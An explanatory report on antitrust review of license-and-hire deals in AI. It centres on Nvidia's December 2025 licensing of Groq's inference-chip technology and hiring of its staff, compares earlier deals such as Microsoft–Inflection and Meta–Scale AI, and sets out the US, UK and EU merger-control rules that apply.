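# The Nvidia–Groq deal and the antitrust debate over license-and-hire arrangements

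## What US merger review covers, and why a license plus hiring can fall outside it

In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a startup with a rival chip. It also hired Groq's founder, president and core engineers. Nvidia did not buy the company, and the firms apparently filed no merger notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). Critics consider the deal a merger that escaped review, while defenders say it consisted of a technology license and hiring, neither of which normally needs government approval.

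An acquihire was originally the purchase of a small startup, often a failing one, mainly for its staff. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) describes how officials and lawyers now also use the word for multibillion-dollar deals in which no company is bought. In the newer form, a license-and-hire arrangement, a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the startup. The press calls this a "reverse acquihire". CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, prefers "HALO", for "hire-and-license-out", in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026).

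The think tank American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* describes the usual sequence. The large firm signs a license, and the startup's key employees immediately resign and join the large firm. The license fee often pays off the startup's investors, and the large firm often pays an additional sum so that the startup will not sue over the lost staff. The startup then continues in a much reduced form.

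### The two statutes

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 determines which acquisitions are unlawful, and the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 which ones companies must report before closing.

Section 7, which Torys quotes, forbids a company from acquiring another's stock or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" lets the government act on a forecast, before prices rise or products disappear. Until 1950, the section covered purchases of stock but not of assets, so a company could avoid it by buying a rival's plant and equipment instead. Congress then added assets, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*. The debate over license-and-hire arrangements is partly about whether the law now has a similar gap.

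The HSR Act adds a timetable for merger review. It applies to acquisitions of "voting securities or assets". Voting securities are those that let the holder vote for a company's directors, now or after conversion. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* notes that controlling interests in partnerships and other unincorporated businesses also count.

The deal must also be large enough. When Nvidia and Groq made their deal the threshold was $126.4 million, the figure that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had approved for 2025. It has been $133.9 million since February 17, 2026, under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). For deals between that figure and $535.5 million the parties themselves must be of a certain size: roughly, one with $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other with $26.8 million.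 Above $535.5 million the size of the parties no longer matters. (The FTC's equivalent for 2025 was $505.8 million.)

Both sides of a reportable deal file with the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. During that time, either agency may demand more documents and information, which lawyers call a second request. The agency can then delay the deal for up to 30 days after the companies supply the material. If it concludes that the deal would break the law, it can ask a federal court for an injunction before the companies combine.

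CCIA cites a speech in which Omeed Assefi, the Antitrust Division's acting head, said the division approved 99.5 percent of mergers in fiscal year 2025. But a dominant firm buying a rival is not a typical filer, and it has more reason than most to fear a second request.

### Hiring, licenses and non-voting shares

Hiring people is not an acquisition under the HSR Act, even when they are a startup's most essential employees. CCIA argues that labor cannot be an "asset" because, under another part of the antitrust statutes, human labor is not a commodity or article of commerce. This is an inference, since Congress left "assets" undefined in the HSR Act, as Judge Edwards observed in *Pharmaceutical Research v. FTC* (2015), and gave the FTC power to define the Act's terms with the Justice Department's agreement. The treatment of hiring therefore rests more on settled practice than on explicit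 direction from Congress.

Licenses are harder to classify because they range from simple permission to use a technology to what is effectively a sale. The staff of the FTC's Premerger Notification Office, which administers the HSR rules, classify them by whether they are exclusive. A non-exclusive license leaves the owner free to use the technology and license it to others, so the staff consider that the owner has not transferred an asset, however much the licensee paid.

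One of the office's informal interpretations concerned a company that planned to take over the servicing of an older aircraft system. It would buy contracts, inventory and tooling from the manufacturer and receive non-exclusive licenses to a trademark and to technical procedures. The FTC staff agreed that only the contracts, inventory and tooling counted toward the threshold.

The FTC staff have also read "non-exclusive" broadly. In another exchange, they classed a license as non-exclusive even though it barred the owner from licensing anyone else. The owner could still make the products itself, but had no plans to. Deal lawyers use these answers as guidance, but they do not bind the Commission.

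CCIA argues that a license and hiring that need no filing separately do not become reportable in combination. The authority for this is weaker than the authority for either element alone. The staff interpretations CCIA cites concern one license added to another, not a license combined with the departure of a company's engineers. In the aircraft case, the parties had specified that the buyer would hire none of the seller's employees.

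Non-voting shares are the other common feature of these deals. Because the HSR Act covers only voting securities, an investor can buy billions of dollars of a company's non-voting stock without filing. A filing may be required if the shares later convert into voting stock, but the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department have complained that by then they may be reviewing a completed deal that has already removed a competitor. Section 7 is broader and applies to "stock" whether or not it carries votes.

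Unlike a non-exclusive license, an exclusive patent license can count as an acquisition under the HSR Act. When an owner gives one licensee the sole right to exploit a patent, and gives up its own right as well, the license is "substantively the same as buying the patent", the FTC wrote in a rule on drug company licenses (Federal Register, 2013). FTC staff had previously looked at whether the licensee received the exclusive rights to "make, use, and sell". Drug developers had begun to keep the right to manufacture, but only to supply the licensee. Under that test, keeping that right took the license outside the HSR Act, even though the licensee still controlled everything that earned money.

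The 2013 provision, 16 CFR 801.2(g), replaced the old test with one based on whether a license transfers "all commercially significant rights". A license does so if only the recipient may use the patent in a given therapeutic area, such as neurology, or for a specific condition within it. The license is still an asset purchase even if the owner keeps limited manufacturing rights or "co-rights" to help develop and promote the drug.

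The FTC confined the rule to pharmaceuticals because all 66 filings for exclusive patent licenses in the five years to the end of 2012 concerned drug patents. Exclusive patent licenses in other industries "remain potentially reportable", and FTC staff (2007) had earlier also treated a fully exclusive trademark license as an asset purchase. The Commission distinguished exclusive patent licenses from ordinary technology licenses, which in its view let the licensee use patented technology without transferring the patent rights.

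The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, challenged the rule in court and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the FTC could write a rule for a single industry when that industry was the only source of the problem. The precedent is limited because PhRMA never disputed that the licenses were asset purchases, and because the court deferred to the agency under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. The FTC can still extend its rules by regulation to cover deals structured to fall just outside them. But the drug rule dealt with owners who could no longer sell the drug on their own account, whereas a company that grants a truly non-exclusive license keeps the whole technology.

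### The avoidance rule

The HSR regulations also contain an avoidance rule, 16 CFR 801.90. The rule, as reproduced by HSF Kramer, requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

This involves two separate inquiries, one of which is about purpose. FTC staff explained in 2019 that they identify the benefit that led the parties to choose the structure, then look at where that benefit came from. If it came from skipping or delaying the filing, the structure is an avoidance device, even if the commercial motive was legitimate. The structure is not an avoidance device if the benefit came from something else, such as a tax saving, and the missed filing was a side effect.

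The other inquiry is about substance: whether the deal, once the agencies disregard its structure, is still an acquisition of voting securities or assets above the threshold. The rule does not itself make anything reportable. A buyer who stops just short of the threshold solely to avoid filing does not break any rule, because the purchase is in substance below the threshold.

Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment subsidiary in 2016 failed both tests. Toshiba needed the proceeds on its books by March 31, which was too soon for a merger review. It sold all the subsidiary's voting shares to a new shell company for $900, and sold Canon a single non-voting share plus options for roughly $6 billion. Neither sale was formally reportable, but Toshiba had already been paid in full and the shell company had no financial stake in how the business performed. Canon exercised its options in December,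 after filing and obtaining clearance. The agencies alleged that Canon had been the real owner since March, and both companies settled.

How a license-and-hire arrangement would fare on the question of purpose depends largely on what the parties wanted. American Action Forum points to speed, because the new employees are at work within weeks, while a merger can take months or years. Under the staff's reading, that is a weak defense to the extent that the time saved is the waiting period, which is roughly what Toshiba gained. CCIA offers a better defense, which is that engineers often leave after a takeover. It cites work by Luca Verginer and colleagues in which inventors in biotechnology were 20 percent more likely to leave after a startup acquisition. A buyer that recruited people directly in order to keep them would have a reason unrelated to the filing.

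On substance, the defenders have the stronger argument. In the enforcement actions HSF Kramer reviews, the buyer ended up with the shares, either through an agent who held them or through a later step the parties had planned from the start. In a license-and-hire arrangement, no such later step follows, and the startup still owns its technology. The firm concedes an exception when a license is non-exclusive on paper but exclusive in fact, such as when the startup dissolves after granting it. The harder case is a startup that survives as a legal entity but has lost the people who made it a competitor, and none of the past actions the firm describes involved one.

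### Challenging a deal that nobody reported

A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. Under the U.S. Code, the agencies' action or inaction under the HSR Act does not bar a challenge "at any time" under another law. FTC staff have likewise said that purchases below the filing threshold are not exempt from Section 7. Either agency may investigate an unreported deal before or after it closes and ask a court to block or undo it.

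Whether a deal must be filed still makes a large practical difference. Without a filing, the agencies may first hear of the deal from a press release. They have no waiting period to gather evidence, and by the time they have a case, the technology and the people have moved. Undoing a completed deal, which lawyers call "unscrambling the eggs", is harder than usual here because a court cannot order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

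Section 7 also requires an acquisition of stock or assets, so a company could argue that a non-exclusive license and a set of employment contracts fall outside it. The FTC's 2013 notice in the Federal Register described the meaning of "asset" under the Clayton Act as "much broader" than its drug-patent rule. That helps the government, but the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* calls it an open question whether existing statutes cover these deals. The agencies could turn instead to the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade and monopolization, but a Sherman Act claim usually requires proving more than a likely loss of competition.

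### A worked example

Suppose that a large chip company wants the technology of Larch, an invented startup worth $1 billion, and that the 2026 thresholds apply.

The chip company first considers buying all of Larch's shares for $1 billion. The shares are voting securities and the price is above $535.5 million, so the parties must file whatever their size. The filing fee is $275,000. They must wait at least 30 days unless the agencies end the waiting period early, and Larch remains an independent competitor during that time.

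Next it considers paying $1 billion for an exclusive license to Larch's patents that bars Larch from using them. Larch keeps its name, offices and staff. A filing is very probably still required, because the FTC treats such a license as a purchase of the patents, although no regulation explicitly applies this rule to chips. If Larch could keep using its patents, informal answers from FTC staff suggest that no filing would be required, even if Larch could not license them to anyone else.

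Finally, the chip company offers $900 million for a non-exclusive license and spends $100 million on pay packages for 80 of Larch's 100 employees. Under the staff's present position, it owes no filing, because neither the license nor the hiring counts toward the threshold. That would still be true if the deal included a block of non-voting shares, but not if it included $150 million of Larch's servers and test equipment, because those assets are worth more than $133.9 million. If Larch shuts down a month after signing, the chip company would be the only remaining user of the technology, and it may have owed a filing even though the license was called "non-exclusive."

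## License-and-hire deals from Inflection to Scale AI, 2024 to 2025

Before the Groq deal, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each paid an AI startup and hired its leaders without buying the company. The table describes those four deals. Most of its details come from three law professors, Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), who reconstructed the deals from press reports.

| Deal | Payment | What the buyer received | Who moved | What stayed behind |
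|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive license ($620 million) and a promise not to sue over the hiring ($30 million) | Two founders and most of about 70 employees | The company, its technology and its chatbot, Pi |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed, reportedly about $330 million | License | The founders and about 66 percent of employees | The company and about a third of its staff |
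| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | License | The founders and about 30 employees | The company and its chatbot app |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14 billion | 49 percent non-voting stake | The chief executive and some senior engineers | The company, its customers and its other staff |

Microsoft paid less than a sixth of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection, while Google paid almost three times Character.AI's $1 billion valuation. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Character.AI bought out investors and employees and kept some of the money to run the business.

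Meta bought shares in Scale AI instead of a license. The shares carried no votes, so the purchase fell outside the HSR Act. About $12.8 billion of Meta's payment was to go to Scale's shareholders as a dividend. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta. Broughman and colleagues quote a press report that executives at both companies worried about attracting regulators' attention and that "the structure was intentional".

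Two more deals in 2025 used the license model again. In July, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, an AI coding startup, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within days, another startup, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf. In September, Nvidia reportedly spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a networking chip startup, and to hire its chief executive and other staff.

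### Why the UK treated a team as a business

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared the Inflection deal in September 2024, but it first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. Its guidance already said that a transfer of employees alone might count as one, but according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never applied that idea to a deal of this kind.

Under UK law, the test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. The law defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, so a deal's legal form matters less than under the HSR Act. In a 2015 case, the UK Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a buyer could have acquired piecemeal by purchasing equipment and recruiting people. The buyer has acquired an enterprise if it gets something more because those assets had already worked together in one business.

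Microsoft argued that it had acquired bare assets. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the company said the employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could license them to anyone. Microsoft said it had taken a license only so that its recruits could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. They now worked on Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot.

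The CMA disagreed because AI products go out of date quickly and their intellectual property soon loses its value unless people with the right expertise keep developing it. It therefore placed the development team "at the core" of any such business, and held that acquiring a team with relevant know-how could count as a merger "even without further assets". Microsoft had also licensed all of Inflection's technology for developing models and chatbots. The team it gained had established projects and shared ways of working, and could continue Inflection's consumer plans immediately. The CMA did not think Microsoft could have assembled such a team on the open market.

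The contracts also made the moves look less like individual job changes. Before Microsoft made offers to all of Inflection's employees, Inflection and its shareholders had to waive any claims over the hiring. Microsoft then agreed to lend some of its new recruits back to Inflection for technical support. Ownership of technology is a poor measure of what a company has kept if the company needs its former engineers to help run that technology.

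The CMA could review the deal only if it also met a size test. Inflection's UK revenue was too low, so the CMA used an alternative test that requires a combined 25 percent share of some product or service. Copilot and Pi each had at most 5 percent of UK visits to 14 chatbot sites, according to CMA data. The deal qualified only because the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. This raised the combined share to between 60 and 70 percent.

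The CMA then found no "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, and its share stayed flat while many rivals gained visits. Its distinguishing feature was a warmer style of conversation, which Inflection called emotional intelligence. Competitors did not see that as a threat, and the CMA thought they could copy it if users came to value it. Inflection had also begun offering its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who had engaged with the models identified any advantage over established products. The clearance therefore rested on Inflection's weakness, so a company planning the same kind of deal with a stronger startup cannot rely much on it.

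### The European Commission and Germany

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows member states to refer deals that fall below the EU's thresholds to the European Commission. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection.

While those requests were pending, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on September 3, 2024 that the Commission could not accept referrals from national authorities that had no power to review a deal under their own laws. The case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-testing firm Grail. Macfarlanes' *Illumina Grail CJEU clips Commission's wings* explains that the authorities that referred that purchase had no such power. After the ruling, all seven states withdrew their Inflection requests. The Commission noted the withdrawals on September 18, the day before its deadline, in a statement that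 IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The Commission never decided whether the Inflection deal harmed competition.

That left Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), to decide whether to review the deal under national law. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection Direct Hiring as a New Challenge for Merger Control* (2025) says that until then the authority had not believed it could use merger control against direct hiring. In November 2024 it concluded that the workforce transfer and the intellectual property terms together amounted to a "de facto takeover" subject to German merger control.

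Germany's Federal Cartel Office still declined to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection lacked "substantial domestic operations" in Germany, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That Microsoft's Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024). German law counts only a target's current activities in the country. LexBlog describes a proposal to also count possible or future activities, which would matter most for startups that have no local business yet.

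The Commission has since tried to revive referrals. WilmerHale notes that in August 2025 the outgoing head of the Commission's antitrust arm reportedly said it was encouraging member states to refer license-and-hire deals below the EU thresholds. The *Illumina* judgment permits such referrals if the referring state can itself review the deal. Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail* points out that several states have given themselves the power to call in deals below their own thresholds, and each new power allows more referrals.

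### The US inquiries

The press reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and in July that the agency had asked Amazon for details about Adept. In May 2025 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's arrangement with Character.AI. Broughman and colleagues still described both FTC inquiries as ongoing in a November 2025 article. As of January 2026, no authority had unwound any of these deals.

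The US agencies may have scrutinized the deals despite the lack of enforcement. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, from the antitrust blog Competition on the Merits, says the agencies certainly had teams reviewing Inflection, Character.AI and Groq, but it provides no documents to prove this. It argues that the structure gives a buyer certainty of closing and a practical advantage in court. Judges tend to want evidence of actual harm, not only a forecast, before they condemn a completed deal.

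The blog does not treat this as evasion. But if the startup is a nascent competitor, the advantage could decide the case, because the harm would be mostly products that the startup never made, which a court cannot observe.

### The loss of young competitors

Broughman and colleagues infer that the buyers chose this structure to get around the antitrust laws, a motive they call anticompetitive. Earlier acquihires usually involved failing startups, so selling the team did little harm. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Scale AI were each worth at least $1 billion on paper, and deals this large would have justified the legal cost of a formal acquisition.

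This is better evidence of a wish to avoid review than of harm to competition, since a company may want to avoid a slow procedure even for a harmless deal. A high valuation also doesn't show that a startup had good prospects. Adept's founders had complained about the time they spent raising money, and the CMA thought Inflection would have faced "significant challenges" in winning customers from its competitors.

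Microsoft also told the CMA that it had not bought Inflection outright partly because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated rationale "to an extent", but that some indicated further motives, which the published decision redacts.

Critics mainly fear what economists call a "killer acquisition", in which a dominant company buys a young rival and shuts down its projects. None of these startups closed when its deal was done. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, turned to business customers and offered its model to outside developers. In August 2024 it announced limits on free use of Pi to save computing capacity. It had effectively stopped competing in consumer chatbots, but judging by the CMA's evidence, users lost little as a result.

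Google's deal with Character.AI is harder to defend because Character.AI had a substantial following in a market where Google also competed. In the CMA's data, Character.AI had between 5 and 10 percent of UK chatbot visits in early 2024, more than Copilot or Pi, while Google's Gemini had between 10 and 20 percent. Character.AI kept its app running after the deal but stopped developing its own large models. That removed an independent developer, but judging how much competition was lost would take an inquiry as detailed as the CMA's.

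Scale AI prepared the data that companies use to train models, so it was more a supplier to Meta's rivals than a rival to Meta. After the deal, it said it would remain independent and would not integrate its operations with Meta's. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the usual competitive concerns may not apply when a startup keeps some operational independence.

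Scale's formal independence did not reassure some of its largest customers or protect its business. Press reports in June 2025 said that Google planned to end its work with the company and that OpenAI was winding down its own, and in July Scale cut about 14 percent of its staff. Because customers could turn to other data suppliers, the deal may have damaged Scale more than it damaged competition.

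### Hoarded talent and lower pay

A company might also hire people mainly to keep them away from rivals. In the speech *Keynote Address*, FTC commissioner Meador (2026) quoted a December 2025 report as saying that "firms may acquire talent not to utilize it productively but to preempt rivals". Caminade and colleagues, of the economic consultancy Analysis Group, wrote that sentence to summarize a concern others had raised. They regard it as an open question whether companies in fast-changing industries could retain skilled workers they underused, and they warn that too much enforcement could discourage investment in startups.

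The theory comes from work such as *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023). As Caminade and colleagues describe its model, the effect on consumers depends mainly on how much the startup would have contributed through its own innovation and how likely the buyer is to waste the startup's staff.

Competition on the Merits objects that in such models the buyer wins by spotting the team before anyone else does, which is hard to believe of people whose skills are worth billions of dollars. The blog adds that poor use of talent is not in itself a loss of competition, so US antitrust law may not reach it. Microsoft did put Inflection's leaders to work, making Mustafa Suleyman chief executive of Microsoft AI and Karén Simonyan its chief scientist.

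Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, offer a different theory, which concerns pay. They argue that a large company that wants only a startup's staff could simply offer them more money, but paying the startup's shareholders removes the employer that would otherwise bid against it. The large company then has monopsony power, meaning it can pay workers less because they have nowhere comparable to go.

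In the basic model, an engineer produces value S at the startup and A at the large company. At the startup she also enjoys a private benefit B, such as belief in its mission. W is the lowest wage either company can pay her. If the large company tries to hire her directly, the startup will bid up to S, so the large company must offer S + B to win her. If it buys the startup first, it pays the shareholders S − W for their lost profit and then pays her W. The total is S, because the large company doesn't have to compensate her for losing B.

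Suppose that A is 120, S is 100, B is 30 and W is 50. Direct hiring fails because the large company would have to pay the engineer 130, and she is worth only 120 to it. The startup keeps her by paying 90, which together with her private benefit of 30 leaves her better off by 120. Under an acquihire, the large company pays the shareholders 50 and the engineer 50, for a gain of 20. She ends up with 50 instead of 120, and the total value of her work, including her enjoyment of it, falls from 130 to 120. In an extended version, the large company can threaten to poach her if the shareholders refuse to sell. That threat lowers the price of the startup, so the deal can be attractive and wasteful even if B is zero.

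The Inflection deal fits part of this account, since the shareholders agreed to give up their claims before the job offers went out. The prediction about pay fits less well. In the model, only a few employers can make full use of the engineer, and Bar-Isaac and colleagues accept that competition from other potential acquirers would weaken the incentive. The CMA found that AI developers were competing for skilled staff with large pay packages. Lower pay is a more plausible worry for less famous specialists with only one or two suitable employers.

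### Mobility, teams and returns to investors

Defenders of these deals point to workers' freedom to change jobs. Caminade and colleagues cite Kah Loon Tham and Stephen Kinsella, who regard such moves as healthy competition for labor and warn that restricting them would limit people's choice of employer. Broughman and colleagues agree that offering a competitor's employee a high salary to leave is good for competition, but they object when a whole team leaves at once and the new employer pays the old one.

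Defenders expect any harm to be temporary because the hired workers can leave again. One study that Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite found that technology workers who arrived through an acquisition stayed 1.75 years on average, against 3.1 years for comparable direct hires. But those workers had not chosen their new employer, whereas Inflection's staff accepted individual offers, so their stays may be closer in length to those of direct hires. CCIA defends the structure as a way to keep people, but keeping them longer also delays rivals' chance to hire them.

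Evidence on earlier acquihires is also of limited use because those deals were much smaller. In a survey of 98 technology acquihires from 2009 to 2013, the average deal involved about six workers, and most cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million.

These deals are also fast, which the American Action Forum considers particularly valuable in AI because competitors quickly overtake the leaders. Moving an intact team may put its skills to better use, and research that Caminade and colleagues review suggests that a team hired together performs better than people hired separately. The CMA relied on much the same fact when it found that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise. The benefit of keeping a team together is real and can support approving a deal after review, but it is a weak reason to exempt the deal from review.

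Investors fund startups partly because they expect to be able to sell them. The professors judged that investors in Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI were well compensated. But investors in Prompt AI, whose staff Apple hired in October 2025, reportedly did not recover all their money.

Broughman and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much value a startup loses if it can't be sold. In the model, a startup can be sold, go public or stay private. A sale and a public offering have the same average value, but each can turn out higher or lower, up to a maximum difference. Ruling out a sale reduces the startup's expected value by between a sixth and a third of that maximum difference. If the average is $1 billion and the maximum difference is $600 million, the loss is between $100 million and $200 million. Investors would then demand larger stakes, and some startups would never raise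 money.

Vanderbilt Law School's *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on Startup Exits* warns that making startups harder to sell will discourage people from funding them. That is an argument for allowing more ordinary acquisitions as much as for tolerating substitutes such as license-and-hire deals. The paper still calls for enforcers to pursue companies that try to get around HSR filing.

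## The Nvidia–Groq deal of December 2025 and competition in AI chips

Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016. Its main product was the language processing unit (LPU), a chip built only for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are more general, and customers use them to train models as well as run them.

The LPU is fast because it keeps a model's weights, the numbers set in training, in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the processor itself. A language model produces its answer in pieces of about a word each, and it normally has to finish one piece before it starts the next. The chip has to read the weights for every piece. A GPU holds most of them in separate, slower memory chips, and its processor can spend much of its time waiting for them. Other chips have some SRAM too, but they use it as a cache, a temporary store for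 data in current use, whereas the LPU uses it as the main store for the weights, as Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) explains.

The drawback is limited capacity. The LPU that Nvidia now sells has 500 megabytes of SRAM, according to a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026). A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need at least 140 of these chips. They must exchange data fast enough to work as one machine, so each chip has 92 links that carry 112 gigabits per second. Each chip also corrects its own clock, because data moves more slowly when the chips' clocks drift apart.

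Groq also ran GroqCloud, an online service where other companies pay to run models on LPUs. Groq raised $750 million in September 2025 at a valuation of about $6.9 billion, according to CNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*.

### What Nvidia received

On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia to "help advance and scale the licensed technology". Groq would remain independent under Simon Edwards, previously its finance chief, and GroqCloud would continue without interruption. The announcement did not include the price or the number of departing staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that about 90 percent of employees were going to Nvidia, a larger share than Amazon had taken from Adept.

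Alex Davis, whose investment firm Disruptive had put more than half a billion dollars into Groq, told CNBC that Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except the cloud business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, however, said in remarks reprinted by the technology site 3DTested that Nvidia was hiring people and licensing technology but "not acquiring Groq as a company".

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) supports Huang on the deal's legal form. Nvidia told investors that it had bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares. Groq still owned its technology and could license it again. But Davis's description fits the economics better, because the license and the engineers gave Nvidia most of what had made Groq a chip company. Groq kept a cloud service and about a tenth of its staff, which left few people to develop its chip design.

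The payments to shareholders also resembled those in a sale. According to Axios, most shareholders were to receive per-share distributions based on a $20 billion valuation, with about 85 percent paid up front, 10 percent in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. Employees moving to Nvidia got cash for the shares they had already earned and Nvidia stock, to be earned over time, in place of the rest. Those who stayed were also paid for the shares they had earned, and received a stake in the future of the remaining company. Unlike in an ordinary takeover, shareholders were paid without giving up their shares.

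### Why the price is $20 billion in some reports and $17 billion in others

The press reported a price of $20 billion, but Nvidia's accounts show a total of about $17 billion. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. Nvidia (2026) reported paying Groq $2.9 billion of that $4 billion in the half year to July 26, which left about $1.1 billion still owed.

The $4 billion includes interest, because Nvidia was paying late. Excluding future interest, Nvidia owed $3.92 billion in January 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Adding the $13 billion gives $16.9 billion, which is also the sum of the two assets Nvidia recorded from the deal: $14.4 billion of goodwill and $2.5 billion of technology.

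In its note on the deal, Nvidia does not explain the missing $3 billion. Its $17 billion figure includes the later payments, so it cannot be only the up-front share that Axios reported, although that share, 85 percent of $20 billion, is also $17 billion.

The stock for departing employees is a more likely explanation. When employees must stay to earn stock, accounting rules generally treat it as pay for future work, so it would not count toward the purchase price. If that stock was worth about $3 billion, both figures could be right. Nvidia's note gives no value for it, so this is a guess.

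### What the accounts say about the substance of the deal

Goodwill, the part of a purchase price not assigned to identifiable assets, made up about 85 percent of the recorded total in the Groq deal. Nvidia attributed this goodwill mainly to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology".

The 85 percent recorded as goodwill covers future technology as well as staff. Nvidia valued the existing technology at what it would cost to recreate, which leaves out much of what the technology might earn and the value of having it years sooner. A method based on expected earnings might have given a higher figure for the technology and less goodwill.

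Nvidia's accounts assign much of the deal's value directly to the team it hired from Groq, whereas almost all of Microsoft's payment to Inflection was formally for the license.

Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill from the Groq deal, in effect treating what it got as a business. Under US rules, a company records goodwill when it acquires a business, but not when it buys a group of assets that doesn't amount to one. Nvidia's own policy describes a test for distinguishing the two. However, its note on Groq never uses "business combination", the accounting term for one company's purchase of another business, and its cash-flow statement lists the $13 billion under "Groq, Inc.", separately from "Acquisitions".

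Under accounting rules, a business must have resources and a process for turning them into something of value, and an organized group of skilled workers can supply the process. Hiring such a group does not count as an acquisition under the HSR Act, however. The accounting test is closer to the CMA's test for an enterprise.

Prosecutors could use the accounts as evidence under the avoidance rule that the deal was in substance the purchase of a working chip business. But the same figures could help Nvidia, because any part of the price paid for staff falls outside the HSR Act. The accounts also do not show whether the deal harmed competition, which depends on what Groq would have done without it.

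### The argument that the deal concentrates computing power

AI companies need large amounts of computing power, so a supplier that dominates AI chips can influence which of them grow and what they pay. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued against the deal in a March 2026 letter to Huang, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They put Nvidia's share of high-end data-center GPUs at roughly 90 percent.

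That figure covers only GPUs, so it overstates Nvidia's share of AI chips as a whole, which include non-GPU chips designed by Google and Amazon. Groq's LPU isn't a GPU either, so Groq had no share of a GPU-only market and the deal left that market unchanged. Critics therefore need to define a broader market, such as all chips used for inference, in which Nvidia's share would be smaller.

Nvidia's profit margins are better evidence of its market power. In the quarter to July 2026, it had revenue of $96.2 billion and kept 75 percent of that after the direct cost of its products. Margins this high suggest that customers have few good substitutes, though a chip shortage would also raise margins.

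The senators accept that inference is more competitive than training, which is why they consider Groq important. A chip that only runs models can win customers by being faster or cheaper at that task, without matching everything a GPU can do. The senators cite a forecast that inference will make up over half of AI workloads by 2030.

Their evidence of Groq's strength comes mostly from people with an interest in the company. One Groq investor said in 2024 that customers found the chips much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's, and Groq claimed on its website that they were up to ten times as energy efficient as GPUs. The price is more persuasive evidence, since Nvidia paid almost two and a half times the value investors had put on the whole company three months earlier. Nvidia might have paid that much because it could make much more of the design than Groq could, or because it wanted to remove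 a threat. The sum was only about 11 percent of Nvidia's gross profit for the year, so even a modest threat to that profit could have justified it.

Critics also doubt that the license is non-exclusive in practice. Another chipmaker may license the LPU design, but it would have to develop the next version without most of the people who created this one. The senators argue that Groq will innovate more slowly and that the license will lose value to everyone except Nvidia. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said the structure could keep a "fiction of competition" alive (also quoted in Techzine's *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it*). Rasgon was assessing the antitrust risk for investors and did not measure the deal's effect on the market.

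Press reports in February 2026 said that OpenAI was dissatisfied with some Nvidia chips and had considered Groq's for certain inference tasks, but that the licensing deal ended its talks with Groq. Later that month OpenAI announced that it would use three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. If the reports are right, a large customer lost an alternative supplier while it was looking for one. The reports do not show that the talks would have led to a purchase, or that OpenAI ended up paying more.

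### Nvidia's production of the LPU

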